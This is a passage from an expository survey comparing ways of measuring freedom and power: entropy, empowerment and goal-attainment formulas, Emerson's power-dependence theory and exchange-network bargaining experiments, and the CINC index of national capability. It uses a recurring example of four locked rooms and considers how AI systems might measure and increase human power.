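The formula meets Sen's objection only if the possible preferences are sensible. If we draw each room's value independently from the same range, as before, the cellar is as likely as the study to be B's favourite, and POWER again ranks menus by their number of options. Arrow meant preferences that this person might turn out to have. Turner and colleagues allow any distribution of goals because they wanted to prove results about agents whose goals nobody knows.

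Averaging also requires us to compare how much B would enjoy music with how much B would enjoy sleep. Foster's "effective freedom" ranking avoids this comparison. One menu gives at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference in the collection. The study and music room together rank above the study and cellar. But we can't rank the study and music room against the study and bedroom, because the first menu is better for music and the second is better for sleep. Russell had the same difficulty with his two artists.

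### Freedom in what people actually choose

The philosopher Patrick Suppes had once accepted an axiom that more options always mean more freedom. Critics replied that some options exist only on paper. Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, therefore looked at what people choose. He measured freedom by the entropy of their choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i. With n options, the value is largest, at log₂ n, when equal shares of people choose each one. Suppes calculated this measure for American presidential elections. The popular votes of 1860 and 1912, which each had four substantial candidates, scored highest, at 1.87 bits. Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 scored lowest, at 0.98 bits.

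The near tie of 1960 scored only 1.03, so the measure responds much more to extra candidates than to a landslide. It also includes only votes cast. In 1860 about four million people in the United States were enslaved and no woman could vote for president, yet that year's election scores as one of the two freest.

Suppes acknowledged that a fair campaign can end in a landslide, and that an even split among many candidates might make a country hard to govern. But he expected that free procedures would usually produce varied results, and election returns are much easier to measure than the freedom of a campaign.

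Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, changed the measure to allow for outcomes that people don't control. He uses the mutual information between people's strategies and what happens to them, given how they actually behave. If people control their outcomes perfectly, this equals Suppes's entropy. Channel-capacity empowerment is its largest possible value. The three measures differ when we apply them to B's four rooms over many days:

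| Situation | Suppes's entropy | Rommeswinkel's measure | Channel-capacity empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open, B varies | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Doors open, B always picks Room 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A porter picks B's room by lot | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Three doors locked | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Rommeswinkel defends using actual behaviour with the example of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. In his simplified account, the law did not require any passenger to give up a seat to another, but drivers told Black passengers to stand for white ones, and a passenger who refused risked arrest and the loss of her job. A model that includes only legal actions leaves out the arrests, while one that includes every possible action counts Rosa Parks and everyone else as free to refuse.

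Suppose one passenger in a hundred refuses to stand and the driver always calls the police when this happens. Passengers have two options, so their channel-capacity empowerment is 1 bit, but Rommeswinkel's measure gives only 0.08 bits, which is closer to how most people would describe their freedom. But the measure would also give 0.08 bits if 99 passengers in a hundred liked to stand and the driver left the other one alone. To tell whether passengers stand because they are afraid or because they like to, we would have to know what they thought of the alternative, and Rommeswinkel designed the measure for cases where nobody has that information.

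He doesn't claim this measure covers everything of value. In his theory, a policymaker adds it to a separate score for how good the outcomes are. This partly answers Sen's objection, since terrible options lower the total even if people control which of them they get. The policymaker also decides which outcomes count as different, for example whether arriving at work late differs from arriving on time.

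### How goal-attainment power works

Heitzig and Potham published a first version of their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They called it "ICCEA power", short for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. In August 2026 they derived most of the formula from axioms.

They first calculate how well a person can attain a single goal. A goal is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in:

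C(g, s) = 1 if goal g holds in state s
C(g, s) = γ × E[C(g, s′)] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, and C is 0 if the process ends without reaching the goal. The average depends on how the person would act with goal g, and on how everyone else and the AI system behave. If the person is certain to reach the goal in t steps, C is γᵗ. For example, if B is in Room 1 with the doors open and γ is 0.9, C is 1 for Room 1 and 0.9 for each of the other rooms.

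The second step combines the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

With ζ set to 2, B's sum is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, so B has 1.78 bits, compared with 2 bits if we ignore the delay.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from their axioms. Neutrality requires that only the values of C matter, not which goals they belong to. Independence requires that a goal equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power. Together with continuity and the rule that an unattainable goal adds nothing, these axioms mean we must add up some function of C over the goals.

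Another axiom favours reliability by requiring power to rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The function must therefore curve upwards. It must also be C raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1, because an equal delay to every goal must not change the ranking of situations. Finally, power over two unconnected parts of life should add up, which requires the logarithm.

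Neutrality and independence closely resemble Pattanaik and Xu's first and third axioms, and they have a similar effect. If every goal is either certain or impossible and we ignore delay, the formula is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. The measure was inspired by Sen, but in these cases it ranks situations by the number of attainable goals, an approach Sen rejected.

The measure differs from a count of reachable outcomes when B might fail to reach them. If B can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and B has 1 bit. If B can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, B can reach four outcomes, each with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and B has 0 bits.

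They prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. A person with full control over four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If a lottery picks among the four whatever the person does, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and its base-2 logarithm gives −2 bits. Being locked in Room 1 gives 0 bits. Channel-capacity empowerment is 0 bits in both of the last two cases because the person has no control, but goal-attainment power is lower in the lottery because it includes a further loss for unpredictability.

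The two measures are nevertheless related. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with each outcome as a goal and ζ set to 1, goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel-capacity empowerment. For larger values of ζ, it is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

max over p(a) of [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′ | A) ]

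Goal-attainment power and channel-capacity empowerment can differ widely. When the porter ignores B's choice on half of days, B gets any room B wants with probability 0.625. With ζ = 1, goal-attainment power is 1.32 bits and channel-capacity empowerment is 0.45 bits. With ζ = 2, goal-attainment power is 0.64 bits and the penalised version of empowerment is −1.10 bits. The theorem shows that the measures belong to the same family, but we couldn't use one to estimate the other.

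### Control and having wishes fulfilled

Sen distinguished between controlling a choice and having things turn out as one would have chosen. If a government wipes out malaria, people can live without the disease, as they would have chosen, though few of them had any control over the programme. Sen counted this as a gain in freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that being spared a disease is good for people but isn't something they are free to do.

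Channel-capacity empowerment is consistent with Cohen's view here. If B catches malaria with probability 1/2 whatever B does, B has 0 bits of empowerment over the outcome, and eradicating the disease leaves that empowerment at 0.

Goal-attainment power does change. Before the programme, the goals "catch malaria" and "avoid malaria" each have a C of 1/2, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 1/2 and B has −1 bit. Afterwards the sum is 1 and B has 0 bits. B's power would rise by the same amount if everyone were certain to catch malaria, because the measure is neutral between goals and can't treat health as the better one. Although the rise resembles Sen's view, it comes from greater certainty, while Sen's point was that people get what they would have chosen.

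In Heitzig and Potham's model, other people can still carry out B's wishes, provided they respond to something B does. If B tells a reliable porter where to go and the porter carries B there, B has 2 bits of power, ignoring delay. If the porter has to guess what B wants from B's character, correct guesses add nothing to B's measured power, because the porter's behaviour can depend on B's goal only through B's actions. Sen would count the help of someone who knows B well towards B's freedom.

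### The best number of options

Sen's influence on goal-attainment power is clearest in its attention to human limits. Two people with the same options may differ in what they can do with them, just as two bicycle owners may differ in how well they can ride. Channel-capacity empowerment assumes that a person could use every action perfectly, but goal-attainment power can include mistakes and habits in its model of behaviour.

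Heitzig and Potham use this to work out how many options an AI system should offer. They assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to β times its value, where the option they want is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A larger β means fewer mistakes. With k options, the person picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Raising this to the power ζ, multiplying by k and taking the logarithm gives the person's power. It is greatest when k is about

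(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19.1, or 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment power | Channel-capacity empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 5.64 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An AI system that maximised channel-capacity empowerment would always add another option, but Heitzig and Potham's measure assigns this person less power with 100 options than with 4.

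But at the supposed optimum, the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. Many people would prefer ten options and fewer mistakes, and a designer can move closer to that by raising ζ. With ζ = 4, the best number of options is about 6, and the person picks correctly 80% of the time. The result also assumes that people face all the options at once. Readers can cope with a library of a million books because they can use the catalogue to narrow the choice in stages.

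Allowing for mistakes also gives an AI system a reason to check before it acts. In another example, a person orders the system to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the system obeys at once and γ is 0.99, C is 0.89 for each goal. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the two answers differ, C rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers C slightly, because the person has more chances to give a wrong answer and each question takes time.

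The 2025 version used a more specific model of human limits. Heitzig and Potham assumed that people act partly from habit and expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. They chose this pessimistic assumption because it means the AI can increase people's power by making binding promises. The 2026 version leaves the model of human behaviour open.

### Which freedoms belong on the list?

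Goal-attainment power is therefore like Sen's approach in that it concerns what people can really do, given their limits. It covers a wide range of goals but leaves out Sen's question of which goals people have reason to value. Suppose B can decide whether to see friends and can choose among four wallpaper patterns. If all eight combinations are certain to succeed, B has 3 bits of power. If A cuts B off from friends but offers eight patterns, B still has 3 bits. Isolation might reduce B's power in the long run, but only if it made other goals harder to attain.

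London and Heidari would forbid this exchange if it left B unable to live a life with enough contact with others. They suggest using Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities as the minimum standards: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; a relationship with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Friends come under affiliation, but wallpaper doesn't clearly fit under any of the ten.

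Sen declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thought the right capabilities depend on what the list is for, and that the people concerned should choose them through public discussion. A survey of poverty in India might need to cover nourishment and schooling, while a study of a rich country might need to include the ability to use a computer. If a theorist fixes the list in advance, the public has less to decide.

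Nussbaum replied that a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter. Some freedoms are trivial, and others are harmful, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute a river. Without a list, she thought, Sen couldn't explain why justice requires protecting bodily integrity but not the freedom to pollute. She described her list as open to revision and left each country to work out the details. Her critics still ask why anyone should accept one philosopher's list. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher and economist, proposed a compromise in which researchers choose a list for each project and publish their reasons.

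Heitzig and Potham cite Robeyns on how hard it is to compile such a list. They also note that an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one, whereas it could use a model of how the world behaves to work out which states people can reach. This is less of a problem for London and Heidari, because they don't intend anyone to automate their criteria. The criteria are meant to help designers and ethicists discuss a system before building it.

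Yet goal-attainment power needs a list too, of possible goals, and how the modeller divides them up can change the result as much as a choice of capabilities could. With one goal for each room, locking three doors reduces B's power by 2 bits. If the modeller instead divides Room 1 into 13 places to sit, each a separate goal, B has 16 goals with the doors open and 13 with them locked, and the loss is only 0.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest making every possible state a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list, but someone still has to decide whether two chairs in Room 1 count as two states or one.

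## How does a position in a network of exchange give power?

Many of the things people want come from other people, who can ask for something in return. The American sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, based a theory of power on this fact. He argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A if B cares more about goals that A can help or hinder, and less if B can easily reach those goals without A. For example, a builder who needs capital depends heavily on a lender if nobody else will lend. Emerson reported two experiments that fit both halves of this definition. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about it, and less when other groups accepted them.

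A also depends on B, so each has some power over the other. If they depend on each other equally, the relation is balanced, but both still have power. Two people who can't do without each other have far more power over each other than two casual friends do.

Emerson didn't specify how to combine the two parts of dependence into a number. One way is to subtract what B could get without A from what B could get with A's help. In the four rooms, B's POWER drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when A locks the doors, so B's dependence on A is 0.3. If a neighbour shows B another way into Rooms 2 and 3, B's POWER without A is 0.75, and the dependence falls to 0.05.

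This calculation reflects B's alternatives but not how much B wants what A controls. If B stops wanting to go anywhere except Room 1, Emerson would say A has lost power over B, but the figure stays at 0.3 because POWER averages over goals B might have.

### Four ways to restore balance

Emerson imagined two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns choosing games. A third child, C, moves in nearby and makes friends with A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why. He thought such a relation could return to balance in four ways:

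- B loses interest in playing with other children.
- B finds other playmates.
- A comes to value B's company more, for example because B admires A.
- B and C join forces, so that A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses.

If B and C merely become friends, each has someone else to play with and A loses power over both. They form a coalition only if they deal with A as a unit, as workers do when a union bargains for them. Emerson also used coalitions to explain authority. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor.

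B can also make A's demands less painful by changing what B values, but this may leave B just as dependent on A. Emerson's example is a girl with a strict upbringing who badly wants to date, and a young man who sees her occasionally and makes sexual advances. If she revises her moral views, his advances are less painful to her, but he can still make new demands because she still wants to date. He loses his power over her if she loses interest in dating.

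The same equation implies that landlords lose power over peasants who give up hoping for land, but Lukes would ask whether the landlords made them give up.

### Dividing 24 points

Emerson and other sociologists later tested these ideas in laboratories. In a typical experiment, the researchers choose who can bargain with whom. Each linked pair can divide 24 points if they agree on the split, but each person can make only one deal per round.

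The simplest interesting network is a line of three people:

1 – 2 – 3

Persons 1 and 3 can deal only with Person 2, so one of them gets nothing in each round. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 agree to take 12 points each. Person 3 would do better by offering 13 points to Person 2, and Person 1 would then do better by offering 14. The bidding continues until Person 2 gets nearly everything, about 23 points in experiments. The simulation in *Exchange Networks* (Bonacich, 2011) works similarly. Simulated people offer more in the round after they miss out on a deal and less in the round after they get one.

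Person 2's advantage depends on the one-deal rule. If Person 2 could deal with both neighbours in the same round, the neighbours would not have to outbid each other.

Persons 1 and 3 could also form a coalition and share whatever they earn. Person 2 would then have nobody else to deal with, and an equal split would give Person 2 12 points and the others 6 each. If Persons 1 and 3 instead gain a link to each other, the network becomes a triangle and all three are in the same position. Emerson called such a network completely balanced, but no deal in it is secure, because the person left out has nothing and can offer one of the other two more. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) calls an outcome stable if no two people could both gain by dealing with each other instead. The triangle has no stable outcome by this definition, and the paper gives an example of another network without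 one.

### The most central person is not always the strongest

In a line of three, the person with the most power is also the most central. In 1983 Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in which this wasn't so. The most valuable deals ran along a line of five people:

1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5

Person 3 is the most central by the usual measures, such as having the shortest routes to everyone else, but Persons 2 and 4 earned more. They are Person 3's only possible partners, and each can instead turn to someone at the end of the line who has no other partner.

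In 1988 Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed an index of the power that a position gives. Each direct partner adds 1 to a person's score. A path of two steps subtracts 1, because it gives the person's partner an alternative. A path of three steps adds 1, because it gives that alternative another partner to exchange with, and the signs keep alternating for longer paths. Two paths of the same length count separately only if they share nobody but the person at the start. Person 2 scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, while Person 3 scores 2 − 2 = 0, as do the people at the ends. Two experiments supported the predictions that Markovsky and his colleagues made from the index.

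Phillip Bonacich, the sociologist who later made the simulation, had responded to the 1983 result with a more general measure of centrality in 1987. In its simplest form, a person's score is

cᵢ = Σ (1 + β cⱼ)

where the sum is over the people j with a link to person i. If β is positive, having well-connected partners raises a person's score, and if β is negative, it lowers it. The table gives the scores in the line of five.

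| β | Persons 1 and 5 | Persons 2 and 4 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A positive β suits the spread of news, since people with well-connected friends hear more. A negative β suits bargaining under the one-deal rule, where it helps to have partners with few alternatives. With β at −0.5, the scores match Markovsky and colleagues' index. But the researcher has to choose β, and the links alone don't show whether people are exchanging news or bargaining.

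### Four people in a line

If we add a fourth person to the line of three, nobody has to miss out:

1 – 2 – 3 – 4

Person 1 can deal with Person 2 while Person 3 deals with Person 4. Markovsky and colleagues' index gives all four people the same score. But in experiments, the two inner people, Persons 2 and 3, get between 7/12 and 2/3 of the points in these deals (14 to 16 points out of 24), according to David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's 2010 textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*.

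A rule called the balanced outcome gives a precise prediction. The economist Sharon Rochford proposed it in 1984, and Cook and Yamagishi proposed it independently in 1992. *Balanced outcomes in social exchange networks* (Kleinberg and Tardos, 2008) introduced it to computer scientists and gave an efficient way to calculate it. The outcome must be stable, and in each pair that makes a deal, each person first gets as much as their best alternative would give them, and the two then share the remaining points equally. A person's best alternative is the most they could get from another neighbour while giving that neighbour as much as the neighbour gets now.

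Let x₂ and x₃ be what Persons 2 and 3 receive. Person 1 has no other neighbour, so Person 1's alternative is worth 0. Person 2 could turn to Person 3, who would want x₃, leaving 24 − x₃ for Person 2. After Persons 1 and 2 have received the value of their alternatives, x₃ points remain for them to share. Therefore

x₂ = (24 − x₃) + x₃/2 = 24 − x₃/2

and, by the same reasoning,

x₃ = 24 − x₂/2

The only solution is x₂ = x₃ = 16, so each inner person gets 16 points and each outer person gets 8. In the line of three, the same rule gives Person 2 all 24 points, because the person without a deal would accept any offer.

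People could reach this result without solving equations. Suppose everyone starts with 12 points and the two pairs take turns applying the rule. Person 2 goes up to 18 and Person 3 to 15, then Person 2 drops to 16.5 and Person 3 rises to 15.75. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2009) proves that such adjustments approach a balanced outcome from any starting point, as long as one exists for the pairs dealing with each other. The paper also notes that balanced outcomes match experimental results quite well.

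Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, object that Person 2's threat to leave isn't credible. If Persons 1 and 2 could no longer deal with each other, Persons 2, 3 and 4 would form a line of three with Person 3 in the middle. Person 2 would then have to compete with Person 4 and would get nothing. Rong and Tang conclude that Persons 1 and 2 both have alternatives worth 0, so each should get 12 points.

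The results differ because each rule makes a different assumption about the rest of the network. The balanced outcome assumes that Person 3 would accept 16 points from Person 2, the same amount Person 3 now gets from Person 4. Rong and Tang instead let everyone bargain again. Their argument is plausible for people who think far ahead, but in experiments the inner people get more than 12, so the threat seems to have some effect.

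A position can therefore give a large advantage in one network and a modest one in another that looks similar. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) identifies two features that predict very unequal deals: some people have only one possible partner, and nobody's partners can deal with each other. The line of four has both features, but the two people in the middle earn much less than the middle person in a line of three.

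The kind of exchange may matter too. Friends and neighbours often do favours without agreeing on what they will get in return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicts that people with better alternatives will use their power less in such exchanges than when they negotiate binding deals. A laboratory experiment supported the general argument but only some of the specific predictions.

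### What the AI measures detect

Suppose each person's option count is the number of people they could deal with, plus one for dealing with nobody, and assume that every offer succeeds. In the line of three, Person 2 has a count of three and the others have two. This ranks them correctly, but in the line of five, Persons 2, 3 and 4 all have a count of three, although Person 3 is much weaker than the other two. The inner people in the line of four also have a count of three, the same as the middle person in the line of three.

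The count is wrong because it includes each person's partners but not the competition for them. If we model the bargaining, we can instead count how many different whole numbers of points each person could get. Suppose people refuse any deal worse than they usually get. In the line of three, if the outer people usually settle for 1 point when they get a deal, Person 2 can get anything from 0 to 23 points, which is 24 outcomes, or 4.58 bits of channel-capacity empowerment. An outer person can get only 0 or 1, which is at most 1 bit. In the line of four, with deals at the balanced outcome, each inner person has 17 possible outcomes and each outer person has 9.

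These figures reflect the differences in position only because we already knew what people would settle for. If we modeled the other people as accepting any offer, or as always insisting on half, we would get different figures for the same network.

Guaranteed value helps distinguish the positions if we calculate it for pairs of people. In the line of three, Persons 1 and 2 can secure 24 points together, and so can Persons 2 and 3, but Persons 1 and 3 can't secure any. If we calculate it for each person separately, everyone's is 0, because nobody can force anyone else to make a deal.

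The line of three has the same structure as Riker's example of voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes, so the Shapley-Shubik index gives Person 2 two-thirds of the 24 points, or 16, and the others 4 each. The index reflects the fact that Persons 1 and 3 can't deal with each other, and it doesn't require a model of how people bargain. But it gives Person 2 much less than the 23 points that people in that position earn in experiments.

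### Dependence networks

In the early 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several computer programs interact, took up a question close to Emerson's. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Jaime Sichman and their colleagues wanted a program to be able to work out which other programs it needed, for which goals, and which programs needed it. They represented each program, or agent, by its goals, its plans for reaching them and the actions it could perform. One agent depends on another for a goal if its plan requires an action that only the other can perform. As in Emerson's theory, this dependence gives the second agent power over the first.

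In the four rooms, B's plan for reaching Room 3 requires someone to unlock the door. If only A has a key, B depends on A. If A and D each have a key that works alone, B needs A or D, and neither alone can keep B out by refusing. If the door needs both keys, B depends on both A and D, and either can keep B out by refusing. A single-agent Markov decision process shows only whether the door opens, while a dependence network also shows whose help B needs.

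Sichman and his colleagues also distinguished mutual dependence, in which two agents need each other for the same goal, from reciprocal dependence, in which they need each other for different goals. Two people lifting a piano depend on each other mutually, while a baker who needs money and a customer who needs bread depend on each other reciprocally. The researchers used these distinctions to help a program choose partners, since an agent that needs something in return is more likely to agree to help.

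But to work out how much an agent will have to give up, a program has to consider both whom the agent needs and whom its partners could turn to instead, as Bonacich's measure does. In the line of five, Persons 2, 3 and 4 each need one of two partners, so their immediate dependence looks the same, even though Person 3 has the weaker position.

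## Is power something one has or a relation one stands in?

Emerson thought of power as a property of a relation rather than of a person. A can have power over B but none over C, even with the same possessions. Yet international relations researchers often treat power as something a country has, and measure it by adding up its people, factories and soldiers. They can test this approach against two centuries of records of wars and disputes.

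### Six shares of the world total

The best-known measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from a research project called Correlates of War. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. The units range from thousands of people to thousands of tons of coal equivalent, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a guide to the data for users of the programming language R. We can't add people to coal, so the project converts each component to a share of the world total and averages the six shares:

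CINCᵢ = (1/6) Σ_k (xᵢₖ / Σ_j xⱼₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the amount of component k that state i has, and the sum over j covers every state. The table uses made-up shares for a world of two states, one populous and poor, the other small and rich.

| Component | Populous state | Rich state |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 80% | 20% |
| Urban population | 60% | 40% |
| Iron and steel production | 50% | 50% |
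| Energy consumption | 40% | 60% |
| Military personnel | 70% | 30% |
| Military expenditure | 20% | 80% |
| CINC score | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The populous state scores higher, although the rich one spends four times as much on its armed forces. Three of the six components count people, and both population figures include city dwellers.

This helps explain some odd rankings. The index put the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1980s, and it has put China above the United States since the mid-1990s. In version 5.0 of the data, China scored about 0.22 for 2012 and the United States about 0.14, although the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces. Israel scored well below Egypt in 1967, when it defeated Egypt in the Six-Day War.

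A single wrong entry can also change the results. Someone once entered Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand, which raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11. If other countries had about 20 million soldiers in total, the mistake raised Russia's share of the world's soldiers from 5% to 43%, and a sixth of that increase is about 0.06, the amount by which the score rose. Every other state's score fell slightly, because the scores always add up to 1. For the same reason, if every country doubles its army, no country's score changes, though each can do more damage.

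J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first results from these data in 1972. They asked whether wars between major powers are more likely when a few states have most of the capabilities, and found that concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. To study a whole system of states in this way, researchers need a number for each state that does not depend on whom it later fights.

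Correlates of War warns that data quality varies greatly between countries and years, and that each component has peculiarities that limit comparisons over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis*, published in April 2026, calls turning power into a measure "fraught with methodological difficulty".

### The same resources against different opponents

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin argued that we can't tell what counts as a power resource until we know who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear weapons, for example, may deter an invasion but do little to get an ally to lower a tariff.

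The Vietnam War is the usual example. The United States was far ahead of North Vietnam on all six components of CINC, but it withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. People often explain such defeats by saying that the stronger side lacked the skill or the will to use its power. Baldwin thought it simpler to suppose that resources suited to one purpose were poorly suited to another. American bombers that could destroy bridges and factories, for example, couldn't give South Vietnam a government its people would fight for.

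Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, disagreed. He thought states use their economic, military and other capabilities in combination, so we have to rank states by all of these together. In his view, the defeat showed that military force is a poor tool for governing another country, not that the United States was weak. This supports ranking states, but it also implies that predicting the war's outcome required knowing more than the ranking.

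Resource measures also omit the costs of using power. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, while the Vietnamese government later put its own side's military deaths at 1.1 million. North Vietnam was willing to bear far heavier losses, and no component of CINC measures that willingness. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1962 that a description of A's power over B should include the costs to A of exercising it and what B would lose by refusing. Dahl drew attention to this work in an appendix to *Who Governs?*. Baldwin thinks that later writers on power have neglected costs, and that this mistake is most dangerous in international relations because it can lead to war.

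The keys to the four rooms show the same dependence on the other party. A always has three keys, but the effect of locking the doors differs from person to person:

| Person | Chance of getting the room they want, doors open | Chance with three doors locked | Effect of A's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wants each room equally often | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C always wants Room 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D wants each room equally often but has spare keys | 1 | 1 | 0 |
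| E wants Rooms 2, 3 and 4 equally often | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect is about 0.44, which is a reasonable estimate if we don't know whom A will deal with, but it is wrong for each of the four people. It also applies only to where they spend the day, since the keys give A no power over what any of them reads.

Some newer indices include relations between countries. The Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, for example, counts diplomatic influence and defence networks as well as resources. But it still combines these into an overall score for each country, which doesn't show whom that country can influence or on what issues.

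### Predicting who wins

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, kept the resource approach but changed what it counts. He argued that population and gross domestic product (GDP) are misleading because they are gross figures. A country has to feed, police and protect its own people before it can use what is left against anyone else, so we should subtract its liabilities from its assets. Historical records of these costs are poor, so he used a rough substitute:

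GDP × GDP per person = GDP² / population

If a country's population doubles while its output stays the same, its score on this measure halves, whereas its CINC score rises. The two measures therefore rank China and the United States differently. With World Bank figures for 2023 at market exchange rates, the United States scores about ten times as high as China on Beckley's measure. If we adjust for lower prices in China, it scores less than three times as high. These estimates differ so much because the formula squares GDP, which magnifies any uncertainty about it.

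Beckley found that his measure identified the winners of wars and other disputes over the past two centuries more often than GDP or CINC did. One of his cases is Britain's defeat of China in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1850 China's economy was nearly four times the size of Britain's, but Britain produced nearly four times as much per person. With these figures, Beckley's measure gives a tie, which is closer to what happened than a large Chinese lead but still doesn't predict two British victories.

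Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the usual way of comparing two states, the capability ratio:

CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

"Prediction, Proxies, and Power" found the capability ratio, a standard measure of relative military power, "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. This verdict is harsher than Beckley's, partly because the tests differ. Most such disputes end without a clear winner, so a measure can be fairly good at picking the winner when there is one but of little use for predicting whether anyone will win.

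Carroll and Kenkel then used machine-learning algorithms to learn from past disputes how to combine the same data. The resulting score, Dispute Outcome Expectations, improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the capability ratio did. The ratio's improvement was very small, so the new score may still get many outcomes wrong. But the gain shows that part of the trouble with CINC is how it combines the data.

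The new score is given to each pair of states rather than to each state. With the capability ratio, if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Pairwise scores don't have to follow this rule, so they can allow for a state whose forces suit one opponent better than another. This answers half of Baldwin's objection, but the score still covers only one kind of matter, the outcome of military disputes.

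The choice of measure can affect other findings. When Carroll and Kenkel used their score in 18 earlier studies of pairs of states, it usually fitted the data better than the standard measure. They also reversed a 2008 result about when states fight. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements had most of the power.

All these tests use disputes that happened. A weak state that expects to lose may give way before a dispute begins, as B did by going to Room 1 while A never touched the keys. The records then omit the cases in which power met the least resistance, and a measure that does badly on the recorded disputes might do better on the ones that were avoided.

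### Four kinds of power between states

Baldwin and Waltz both had in mind what one state can do to others. In *Power in International Politics* (2005), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall thought this was too narrow. They asked whether power works through what actors do to one another or through the social relations that make them the actors they are. They also asked whether the connection between the parties is direct or diffuse, which gives four kinds:

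| | Direct connection | Diffuse connection |
|---|---|---|
| Through what actors do | *Compulsory:* a navy blockades a port | *Institutional:* voting rules at an international lender favour rich countries |
| Through what makes them the actors they are | *Structural:* employers and workers hold unequal positions that exist only in relation to each other | *Productive:* experts class a country as a "failed state", and other governments treat it accordingly |

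CINC mainly counts resources for compulsory power. Institutional power can work at a distance, through rules that other people apply years after someone wrote them. Productive power, an idea that draws heavily on Michel Foucault's work, concerns the categories people use to understand themselves and others.

Formal measures can deal with a blockade or a voting rule, because either one changes the probabilities in a Markov decision process. Structural and productive power are harder to deal with because they affect who the agents are and what they can do, which the modeller has to decide before writing down such a process. In the four rooms, A's advantage comes from holding the position of keyholder, and B would be no better off if someone else took it over.

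### One number for every purpose

POWER resembles a resource index such as CINC in giving one number to a whole situation. CINC averages six components, and POWER averages over the goals an agent might have, so its value doesn't depend on what the agent later wants. We can't infer from a high score on either whether its holder could get a particular person to do a particular thing.

POWER and the other formal measures depend on what an agent can bring about, whereas CINC counts only a state's resources. Suppose A holds three keys and B gets a spare set. A resource index for A stays the same, because A still has three keys. But A's channel-capacity empowerment over where B spends the day falls from 0.56 bits to 0, because locking the doors no longer affects B. The formal measures can therefore reflect other people's defences, if the modeller includes them.

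A measure is relational in Baldwin's sense when we define it against a named other party. Oberman's guarantee against a particular adviser and the calculation of B's dependence on A are both examples. These measures require more work. Ten people form 90 ordered pairs, and covering five subjects for each pair would take 450 calculations.

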